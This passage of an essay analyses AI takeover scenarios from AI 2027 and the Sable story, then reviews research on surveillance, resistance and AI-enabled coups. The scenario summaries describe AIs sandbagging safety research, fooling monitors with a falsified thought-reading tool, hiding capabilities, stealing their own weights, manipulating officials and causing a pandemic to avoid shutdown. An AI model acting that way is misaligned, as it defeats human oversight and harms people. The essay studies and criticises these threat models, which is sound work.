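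A footnote in AI 2027 estimates how much of Agent-4's thinking the company could check. If monitoring gets 1 per cent of the computing power, and the monitor needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to process the same material, it can examine a tenth of Agent-4's processing. Bentham would have thought such checks frequent enough to stop an escape that took a long time. But his prison inspector could recognise an escape tunnel, and Agent-3, the monitor, often cannot understand what Agent-4 is doing.

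Agent-3 notices that something is wrong. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been putting effort into doing the research badly. The probes also show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In October the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

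In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The evidence is circumstantial, the probes are known to give false alarms, and a pause might let DeepCent, which is two months behind, take the lead. Waiting for better evidence would also be risky, since a month of tests would give Agent-4 about four years of thinking time.

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 doesn't need cameras everywhere because it reads the company's emails and internal messages, and almost every official who has access to it talks to it for hours a day. Within months, according to AI 2027, it will know "everything of consequence going on in OpenBrain and the U.S. government". It can predict what evidence would alarm the committee, and it makes sure none appears. It also builds a tool for reading AI thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports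 that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

People still have chances to stop the takeover. China, which is falling behind, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In December 2027 people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it avoids an open coup and behaves like an exceptionally good lobbyist. Those who warn about it sound foolish because earlier predictions of AI disasters have not come true. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

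Agent-5 then takes over more and more of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces both, but the new AI serves their goals rather than either country's. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases because people are in the way of its factories.

In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two people's votes decide whether humanity survives. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then take versions saved in different weeks, isolate them like the inmates of Bentham's prison, and ask each one the same questions. Because the copies cannot agree on a story, their lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain's next AI is weaker and has to reason in English, so people can read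 its thoughts and catch it if it plots.

This ending leaves a small number of humans in control. The committee lets all its members read the record of every conversation with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it against the others. The public cannot read these records. By 2029 the government has a "superintelligent surveillance system", which mostly fights real crime, and the AI is so good at public relations that it defuses much of the dissent. The scenario leaves open whether the committee will give up its power or keep it for good. If the members agreed to keep it and had all the AIs on their side, even Congress could do little.

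Kokotajlo and his colleagues preferred slowing down to racing but did not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, that ending was harder to write because they had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* went further, calling the race ending the only realistic one and finding "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on a later proposal, which Larsen defended, for the major powers to agree on a verified slowdown. This would spread development over perhaps a decade, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has to decide within weeks.

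### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the danger of superintelligence. Their story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins when a company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, overnight, using 200,000 chips to run it for sixteen hours on difficult mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think what Sable thinks in that time, if each of its units of thought were worth one English word.

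Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape and has alarms to detect thoughts of escape. But it tested these precautions on earlier models, and during the night Sable develops a way of thinking that the alarms do not detect. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but decides not to because the proof would attract attention. In the morning, nobody at Galvanic suspects anything. The engineers are pleased with the results and train Sable to think more in the ways that produced them, which also trains it to follow the plan it made overnight. After this, Galvanic can no longer easily stop it.

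Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, and secretly replaces a smaller model Galvanic is about to release to the public. Through this model, it can keep a file on every person and decide how to manipulate each one. Colossus keeps such files too, but everyone knows it is in charge, while Sable's users think they are talking to a helpful product.

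For a long time Sable is far from all-powerful. It can't safely redesign itself, because that might alter its goals. It can't enter the isolated networks of some military laboratories, and it needs human workers to keep its machines running. It deals with the last problem by causing a pandemic through a researcher who gets the blame. Only Sable's public version can design a treatment for each patient quickly enough, so people devote every suitable chip in the world to running it and can't switch it off without abandoning the sick. HAL had the same kind of hold over Bowman, but Bowman knew HAL was threatening him, while the people who depend on Sable don't know it caused the pandemic.

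Robots gradually replace the workers who die. Three years after the test, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it and quickly becomes a superintelligence. It may kill the remaining people deliberately, or they may die as a side effect of its engineering, which heats the Earth until the oceans boil.

On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It's *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* accepts that better network security and stricter control of biological laboratories would help a little. But it argues that a superintelligence would find another route, and that the only realistic time to stop one is before it exists. This argument applies better to Sable at the end of the story than in its first three years, when it is not yet a superintelligence, it still depends on people, and ordinary network isolation keeps it out of some laboratories. Stronger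 defences might have exposed it during that period.

### How they differ from films

Unlike AM, which tortures people because it hates them, Sable and Agent-5 have no particular feelings about people, who are using land and materials that the machines want. Neither story has a long war like the one in the *Terminator* films. In AI 2027, most people die within hours, more than two years after the last good chance to prevent it.

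Those two years are among the best in human history, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Every week without treachery makes people trust the machines more. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" is the most similar of the stories in earlier sections, because its Machines also defeat their opponents without letting them know there was a contest.

A takeover that nobody notices gives an author fewer battles to explain but makes the story hard to test. A world with a trustworthy AI and a world with a patient, hostile one would look much the same until the end, so a believer in the story could treat any reassuring evidence as part of the deception. The first part of AI 2027 partly avoids this problem, because researchers could check a real system for the odd results that Agent-4 shows when noise is added. Sable leaves much less evidence for Galvanic to find.

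### The dispute over scenarios as argument

Vague claims about the future frustrated Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Their scenario includes a date, a vote and a security failure, any of which could be wrong. Critics would have had nothing definite to attack if the team had written only that a cleverer AI would find some way to win. The team also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it was still useful to work through a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one.

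The team also cited a less detailed scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and AIs that reason in written steps. That record is a good reason to take his forecasts of technology seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his forecasts of what a hostile AI would do, because nobody has yet observed a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim much less for their plot. They say in a coda that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a real prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, who can predict losing but not the moves Stockfish will make. AI 2027 also uses chess, but to explain why its authors became less certain as the AIs in their scenario grew more capable. The comparison with Stockfish assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A good player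 with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one, and early in the story people have nearly all the pieces.

Critics can object that a long story is unlikely because so many things have to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true (0.8 to the power of 10). A defender can reply that many other stories have the same ending. If there were twenty independent routes to a takeover, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 88 per cent. AI in Context changed several steps of the Sable story, partly to make Sable more like existing AIs, and still reached a catastrophe.

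But the routes are not fully independent, because they share some requirements. They all need an AI that wants something its makers do not want and can hide this for long enough. If c is the chance of that, and r is the chance that at least one route then works, the chance of a takeover is:

P(takeover) = c × r

If c is 20 per cent and r is 88 per cent, the answer is about 18 per cent. Adding more routes could never raise it above 20 per cent. A new plot about a clever escape may persuade readers that r is high, but it gives them little evidence about c, which is the subject of much of the disagreement. Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint about the book's argument in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

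Detail can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked others about a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates because the earthquake gave them a cause they could picture, even though every such flood would also be a flood in North America.

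The title of AI 2027 may have had a similar effect. To prevent misunderstandings, the team added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. If an event has a 15 per cent chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event probably won't happen then. In *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that the Sable book's story came with suitable warnings that it was only an example, but readers may remember the plot for longer than the warnings.

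The opponents in these stories can also seem too passive, though not in the first half of AI 2027, where people leak documents and protest, and foreign governments demand a pause. After the vote, the rest of the world mostly watches. Displaced workers flock to build the robot factories, and nobody organises a strike. AI 2027 attributes this to people becoming rich and the AI being popular. It adds that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. But lobbyists usually have other lobbyists working against them, and Agent-5 has hardly any effective opponents in Washington.

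AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. This answers part of the objection and brings the story closer to *Person of Interest*, in which people's fate depends on a contest between machines.

In the Sable story, people mobilise every laboratory and computer they have to fight the disease, but they do not know who made it.

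### How the forecasts have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. The committee's vote comes thirty months after the scenario's publication. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the vote would come after about forty-six months, in early 2029. This estimate is rough because in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so a small early delay could grow or disappear.

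The results behind this average vary widely. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast and had pulled further ahead since the grading. The forecast of how much AI would speed up research did much worse. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high. When it made that estimate, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

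These grades measure how fast AI is improving, not whether it will turn against people. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Even if real AI companies had matched every forecast of OpenBrain's revenue and computing power, this would not show that their AIs were plotting.

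Sceptics have also made checkable forecasts. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. Both predictions are more open to dispute than a revenue figure.

Some steps in the stories can be tested long before any takeover. Evidence that many copies of a real AI had worked together without permission would support the claim that copies can coordinate. If they had done so after someone cut the links between them, it would also cast doubt on the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which isolating the copies works well. Neither finding would show that the AIs wanted power, since they might have been cooperating on an ordinary task. How quickly people noticed would also matter, because at fifty times human speed, Agent-4 could do more than a year's worth of planning in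 nine days.

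## What real surveillance does to real opposition

Many people have lived under governments that tried to watch everyone, and researchers have measured how government surveillance affects trust, reading and protest. All the governments they studied needed people to act on what the surveillance found, but a machine ruler like Colossus or Agent-4 might not.

### The Stasi's informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees in the 1980s and 142,000 unofficial informers. Together they were about one in 75 East Germans, far fewer than the one in ten that a state with a telescreen in every home might need. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open violence. It might spread a story about a dissident that was just true enough to make his friends suspicious, or keep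 a student out of university because of his opinions.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured the lasting damage of Stasi spying by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. Each district office decided how heavily to spy, while the central government controlled almost everything else, so two such counties could be much alike except in their number of informers. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where residents already distrusted the state, they used only the part of the difference that came from the policy of the district as a whole. Their data came from a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990, and they classified people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

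In the average county, about 38 people in every 10,000 were spying for the Stasi. An increase of 14 per 10,000 (one standard deviation) lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to the 46th. People from the more heavily watched counties were also more willing to retaliate when wronged, less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. They earned about 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi had gone.

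Secret police can evidently damage the trust that an opposition needs, as writers of dystopias assume. But the survey began after the regime fell, so it cannot show how many protests the informers prevented. The informers did not stop about 70,000 people from marching through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the armed police and soldiers waiting there did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and protesters were occupying Stasi offices before the end of the year.

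The economist Timur Kuran explained in "Now Out of Never" (1991) why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People under a repressive government hide what they think, so the police and the opposition can both underestimate how many would join a protest. Suppose ten people want the government gone. The first will march alone, the second will march if one other person does, the third if two do, and so on. All ten end up in the street. But if the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first person marches. The police could have accurate files on all ten people's opinions and still not know which outcome to expect. A ruler that also knew how cautious each person was could stop the protest from growing by frightening or persuading only one of them.

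Surveillance can also provoke people. In communist Poland, secret police surveillance led to more protest but less sabotage. Opposition groups, including chapters of the trade union Solidarity, kept their members from breaking the law so that the government would have no excuse to attack them.

### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial recognition helps the Chinese police suppress unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. This makes its effect on unrest hard to measure, because the places with the most facial recognition are also likely to be the most restless.

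The researchers used the weather to address this problem. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether an area would have unrest too. The researchers then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in this technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half or more, but cameras alone had no detectable effect. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no detectable effect either, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run cities having more technology and less unrest.

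The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The result for cameras alone makes sense, because a recording does little until someone identifies the people in it and acts. Identification takes much less work with software, but action still takes police. Forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their new recruits had desk jobs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the researcher Han Zhang's idea of a "two-layer panopticon". Information alone does not stop protest, so rulers have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers to use it, and in the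 past could hardly tell whether these people were patrolling. In Zhang's second layer, the ruler watches these agents to make sure they do their jobs, whereas Bentham wanted the inspectors inspected to protect the prisoners.

Surveillance can also stop protesters before they gather. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*, police in Moscow reportedly use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to a demonstration. Police who already know whom they want avoid many of the false alarms that come from searching a whole population for plotters.

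China's surveillance system did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to object to Covid restrictions and censorship. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although it was also under pressure from the economy and the spread of the virus. The police later traced and detained some of the protesters. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that the technology's political effects depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society, and that autocracies do not simply benefit from it. The 2022 protests fit that view, since facial recognition can make protests less frequent without preventing them all.

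### What people do when they know they are watched

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about American surveillance of the internet. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), used the disclosures to test whether people read less about sensitive subjects once they know the government may be watching. Penney used a US Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords to choose 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and tracked their readership over 32 months. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth after June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

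Views of the terrorism articles on English Wikipedia immediately dropped by more than 30 per cent in June, or by just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, whose readership jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views that month, so only about ten percentage points of the drop were specific to terrorism articles. Articles about security agencies and infrastructure, which readers had less reason to avoid, showed no statistically significant drop. Readership of the terrorism articles had been rising before June and kept falling afterwards.

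Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring because two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon in April. If so, some of the decline would have happened anyway, and the comparison articles cannot rule this out because they cover other subjects. The programmes had already been running for years, so if the disclosures did cause the drop, readers were responding to the knowledge of surveillance. They were avoiding a legal activity, much as Foucault would have expected. But most of the reading continued, and looking up fewer articles about terrorism is very different from giving up on opposition.

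People's reactions may also depend on what they think the surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, proposed that people weigh its benefits against its risks. They ran two survey experiments in China, with more than 2,000 respondents, to study how reactions depend on whether people know that the state intends to control them and on how intrusive the surveillance is. By this reasoning, a camera that people think is for catching thieves may become much less acceptable once they learn it is for catching protesters. A machine that gained power by being useful, as Sable does, would therefore have good reason to hide its aims.

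The form of punishment matters too. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people choose how openly to dissent according to how much they want to, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is. It compares a uniform punishment for all dissent with one that grows with the offence. Suppose someone gains one point of satisfaction for each degree of openness, up to ten, and expects to lose six points for any dissent. A mild complaint at level five would leave her one point worse off than silence, but speaking out fully would leave her four points better off. A ruler that detected all dissent and punished it equally would therefore silence many people but give the rest no reason to limit themselves to mild complaints.

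### How people adapt

The sociologist Gary Marx catalogued ways of evading surveillance in "A Tack in the Shoe" (2003). The title refers to a trick for beating a lie detector, which compares a person's reactions to harmless questions with their reactions to important ones. Stepping on a hidden tack during the harmless questions can make the reactions look alike.

Marx described eleven ways people resist surveillance. They find out where it is, avoid it, follow somebody else through a controlled door, or hand in another person's urine for a drug test. They distort results, block signals, disguise themselves, break equipment or refuse to take part. They may also get help from the people doing the monitoring, or monitor them in return. Marx thought the advantages of new surveillance techniques were often short-lived, at least in liberal democracies, because watching everyone is expensive and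 people learn how the techniques work. But many of these moves help one person get past a system without changing it, as when a worker cheats on a drug test and the employer keeps testing people.

Protesters have used some of the same tactics collectively. *An end to privacy* mentions masks in Chile and Argentina, and umbrellas and lasers used against cameras in Hong Kong. Activists in London painted their faces with patterns meant to confuse recognition software, although experts warned that newer systems might not be fooled. Hiding also weakens a protest politically, because a demonstration works partly by showing how many people are willing to be seen at it. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes 2026 as a turning point. Protest that shields its participants may become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations,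 or surveillance may give states a lasting advantage.

A machine could learn from each evasion much faster than human guards do. If a trick has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each time someone uses it, it would last about fifty uses on average at a single checkpoint. If guards at a hundred checkpoints learned only from their own experience, it would last about 5,000 uses in all. If one machine ran every checkpoint and learned from the first discovery, the trick would last only about fifty uses in total.

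### When enforcers stop obeying

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, and each had at least 1,000 participants. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted many more people, partly because joining them took less physical strength and was less dangerous. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the people ordered to stop it.

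That connection matters because a ruler needs other people to arrest a crowd. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that a ruler's power depends on the cooperation of many people, who can withdraw it. In the Philippines in 1986, crowds blocked the tanks that President Ferdinand Marcos had sent against rebel soldiers. The troops did not fire, more of the armed forces changed sides, and Marcos fled the country. The crowd in Leipzig also succeeded because the security forces did not use their weapons.

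One soldier's refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and the army went in and killed many people. Like the ten possible marchers in Kuran's account, a soldier has to judge whether others will join him. This is also why rulers watch their own officers, and why Zhang's second layer of surveillance could be as important to them as the first.

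In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had reached about 65 per cent in the 1990s but had been below 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 per cent. Digital surveillance may have contributed to the decline, but Chenoweth also noted that recent movements were smaller at their peak, relied too heavily on street demonstrations, and more often had a violent fringe, and that governments had learned from one another how to divide their opponents.

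These figures may understate what surveillance can do. A database of campaigns with at least 1,000 participants leaves out any movement that the police break up when it has fifty members, so it doesn't count the failures caused by the most effective repression. The comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also uncertain, because people may choose violence more often where the government is already too brutal for peaceful protest to work.

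### Rulers who need no soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for human cooperation. Anyone trying to seize power in a country today has to recruit soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. If AI systems could fight, plan and run the government, a head of state or the leader of an AI company could do without most of these people.

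"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A leader could openly build AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could also hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state, and those systems could pass it on if they helped design their successors. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The paper's proposed safeguards include AI systems that follow the law rather than one person's orders, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

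Replacing people with copies of one AI system would also change the odds of a refusal. If twenty officers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. Twenty copies of an AI with the same 5 per cent chance would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of any refusal would stay close to 5 per cent. But if they did refuse, the ruler would lose all twenty at once. The choice of whom military AI should obey is therefore very important, and it has to be made before AI takes over the army's work.

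Davidson and his colleagues were mainly worried about human usurpers. Their argument also applies to an AI ruler, since a machine that could fight and govern would not need to recruit people to do it. If it controlled the weapons of separate units directly, it would not need to win their loyalty either. But the argument is conditional, because no government has yet replaced its army with machines, and nobody knows how reliable such an army would be in a revolt.

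Critics can reply that a machine would still depend on people for power, repairs and new chips. A modern chip factory needs specialised equipment from companies in several countries. Until robots can do all this work, power-station workers and engineers would have the leverage that soldiers once had.

But a refusal by engineers may take a long time to work. If a tenth of the machine's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about 35 per cent of them after ten years. Cutting off its power would work much sooner, but would also leave hospitals and water pumps without electricity unless people could isolate the machine's supply. Striking workers also need protection. Strikes against dictators have sometimes succeeded because the police and soldiers would not force people back to work. An AI with armed robots or missiles would not need police or soldiers, so it might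 be able to force the engineers to keep repairing it.

The reply is therefore strongest early in a takeover, when the machine has few weapons of its own and depends on people for almost everything. It weakens as the machine builds more robots, and people may not know how much time they have left.

### From human rulers to a machine

The findings about how people behave under observation are the safest to apply to a machine. Readers who avoided Wikipedia articles because a government might be watching would have at least as much reason to avoid them if a superintelligence might be. The Stasi's effect on trust is less certain to carry over. East Germans had to wonder whether a friend was an informer, but a machine that listened through microphones would not need informers. People might then fear their telephones but still trust one another when no microphone was near. A machine that could imitate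 a friend's voice or messages might damage trust more than the Stasi did, at least when people were not face to face.

Nobody can work out the effect of total surveillance by extending the figures from partial surveillance. Beraja and colleagues estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition in China removes a quarter of the effect of unrest-prone weather. If each further increase removed the same amount, four would remove the effect completely. If each removed a quarter of what was left, 32 per cent would remain after four (0.75 to the power of 4). The estimate fits both patterns, and there is no data from a country that has carried surveillance to its limit.

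All the governments in Chenoweth and Stephan's data needed people to carry out their orders, and many of the successful campaigns relied on some of those people changing their minds. The success rates for civil resistance are therefore no guide to the odds against a machine. As with a human ruler, though, people have some power over a machine as long as it depends on work that only they can do. To use that power, they have to know that they are in a conflict, which the people in the story of Sable don't.

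## What most AI stories show, and what their audiences fear

East Germans knew the Stasi from their own and their neighbours' experience, but nobody has lived under a machine that watches everyone. Beliefs about one must come from elsewhere, and fiction is an obvious candidate. Cultivation theory, which concerns how media affect beliefs over the long term, offers a way to test this. Researchers first establish what the stories mostly show, then check whether people who see many of them are more likely to believe it.

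### How cultivation research works

The American communication scholar George Gerbner began the project behind the theory in 1967 with a study of television violence. In a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), he and four colleagues explained that every year they coded a week of American television drama, recording the settings, the characters, what the characters did and how things turned out for them. When they wrote the chapter, they had coded more than 2,400 programmes and 46,000 characters.

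The researchers then turned these patterns into survey questions about the real world. Television characters meet violence far more often than real people do, for example, so a high estimate of one's own chance of being attacked counts as a "television answer". The researchers divided respondents into rough thirds by how much television they watched and compared heavy viewers with light viewers of a similar background. If 50 per cent of heavy viewers and 40 per cent of light viewers give the television answer, the "cultivation differential" is ten percentage points.

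The effect is usually small. Across 406 samples collected since the 1970s, the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs is about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If viewing and belief both follow a bell curve, someone who watches more than average has about a 53 per cent chance of holding the belief more strongly than average, compared with about 47 per cent for someone who watches less. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 66 samples on social media use and found a similar correlation of 0.12. An effect this small could matter across a whole population but would be hard to notice in any one person.

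Gerbner and his colleagues measured total viewing because they thought the same patterns appeared in every kind of programme, and that people who watched a lot of one kind also watched a lot of the others. Total viewing makes less sense as a measure for AI, which is absent from most cookery programmes and police dramas, so researchers who study AI usually ask about science fiction instead. It is unclear whether this narrower measure should have a stronger or weaker link with beliefs. In television research, total viewing has had the stronger link, but on social media Hermann and colleagues found stronger links for exposure to specific content.

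Crime researchers can also compare people's answers with police figures, but nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is. So a survey could show that science fiction fans expect a takeover more than other people do, but it couldn't show which group is closer to the truth.

### What the stories show

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, published a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, most of them Western and in English. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer (immortality) but may lose their humanity in the process (inhumanity). They hope to be free of work (ease) but may find that nobody needs them (obsolescence). A machine that meets all their desires (gratification) may leave them with no wish for human company (alienation). AI may give its owners power over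 others (dominance) but may use that power against its owners (uprising).

The last pair, dominance and uprising, is the closest to the stories about all-seeing rulers. The American government in *Colossus* wants dominance through a deterrent nobody can defeat, and gets an uprising. But the humanoids in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" take over by offering ease, and they never stop serving people according to their own idea of service. Counting only uprisings would therefore miss some of the most complete takeovers in fiction.

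Cave and Dihal's categories come without counts of the works in each, so they cannot show whether stories about uprisings are more common than stories about ease. Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues came closer to a count in 2022. With science fiction critics and writers, they chose 115 fictional AI systems, scored each on nine characteristics, and used a computer to find groups of similar machines. The four groups were human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. A computer that runs a city, like Alpha 60 in *Alphaville*, would probably fit best in the infrastructure group. But Osawa's team chose the systems partly for their variety, so a group's size is not a measure of how common such machines are in fiction.

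Andrew Hudson, Ed Finn and Ruth Wylie analysed almost 100 recent science fiction stories about AI for a 2023 paper. They were interested in the gap between the killer robots familiar from fiction and the problems governments are likely to face soon. They concluded that AI remains deeply ambiguous in both fiction and policy because people struggle to say where a machine's agency begins and ends.

None of these studies reports how often the machine watches everyone or how often people who resist it win. To find out, someone would have to take a representative sample of stories and record whether the machine has total surveillance, whether anyone opposes it, and who is in control at the end. Without that data, the claim that AI stories teach people that resistance is hopeless rests on memorable examples.

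The answer would also depend on whether researchers counted stories or audiences. Suppose nine novels with 10,000 readers each end with the machine in control, and one film with 100 million viewers ends with its defeat. The machine wins in 90 per cent of the stories, but more than 99.9 per cent of the audience has seen it lose. Real stories may follow a similar pattern, since far more people have seen the *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible* films, in which the humans usually win something, than have read *Colossus* or "With Folded Hands".

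People also learn about AI from the news, which has been more cheerful. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) examined 114 stories that large American newspapers and television networks ran between March and October 2020. Of these, 55 per cent used a "social progress" frame, which presents AI as a way to improve life, and 33 per cent used a "Pandora's box" frame, in which a technology gets out of control or leads to catastrophe. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarising views of the technology. One said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes for vivid stories, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

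Most of the works researchers have catalogued are in English, so it matters whether people elsewhere know the same stories. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed public opinion in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–2023. They used the four of Cave and Dihal's categories that bear most directly on weapons, including dominance and uprising. People in all four countries recognised the ideas in English-language popular culture, with some variation, but the researchers also found distinct ideas, particularly in India and Japan. Respondents were often unsure about AI weapons, leaned towards a negative view of them and mostly supported regulation. The researchers did not claim that the stories had caused these opinions, and they warned that audiences may not find the same meaning in a film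 as the academics who write about it.

### What people say they fear

In *Scary Robots*, also published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of the British public about all eight hopes and fears. Those who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. The respondents also said which ideas they had come across before and how likely they thought each was to come true.

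| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
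| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Become more appealing company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Supply smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

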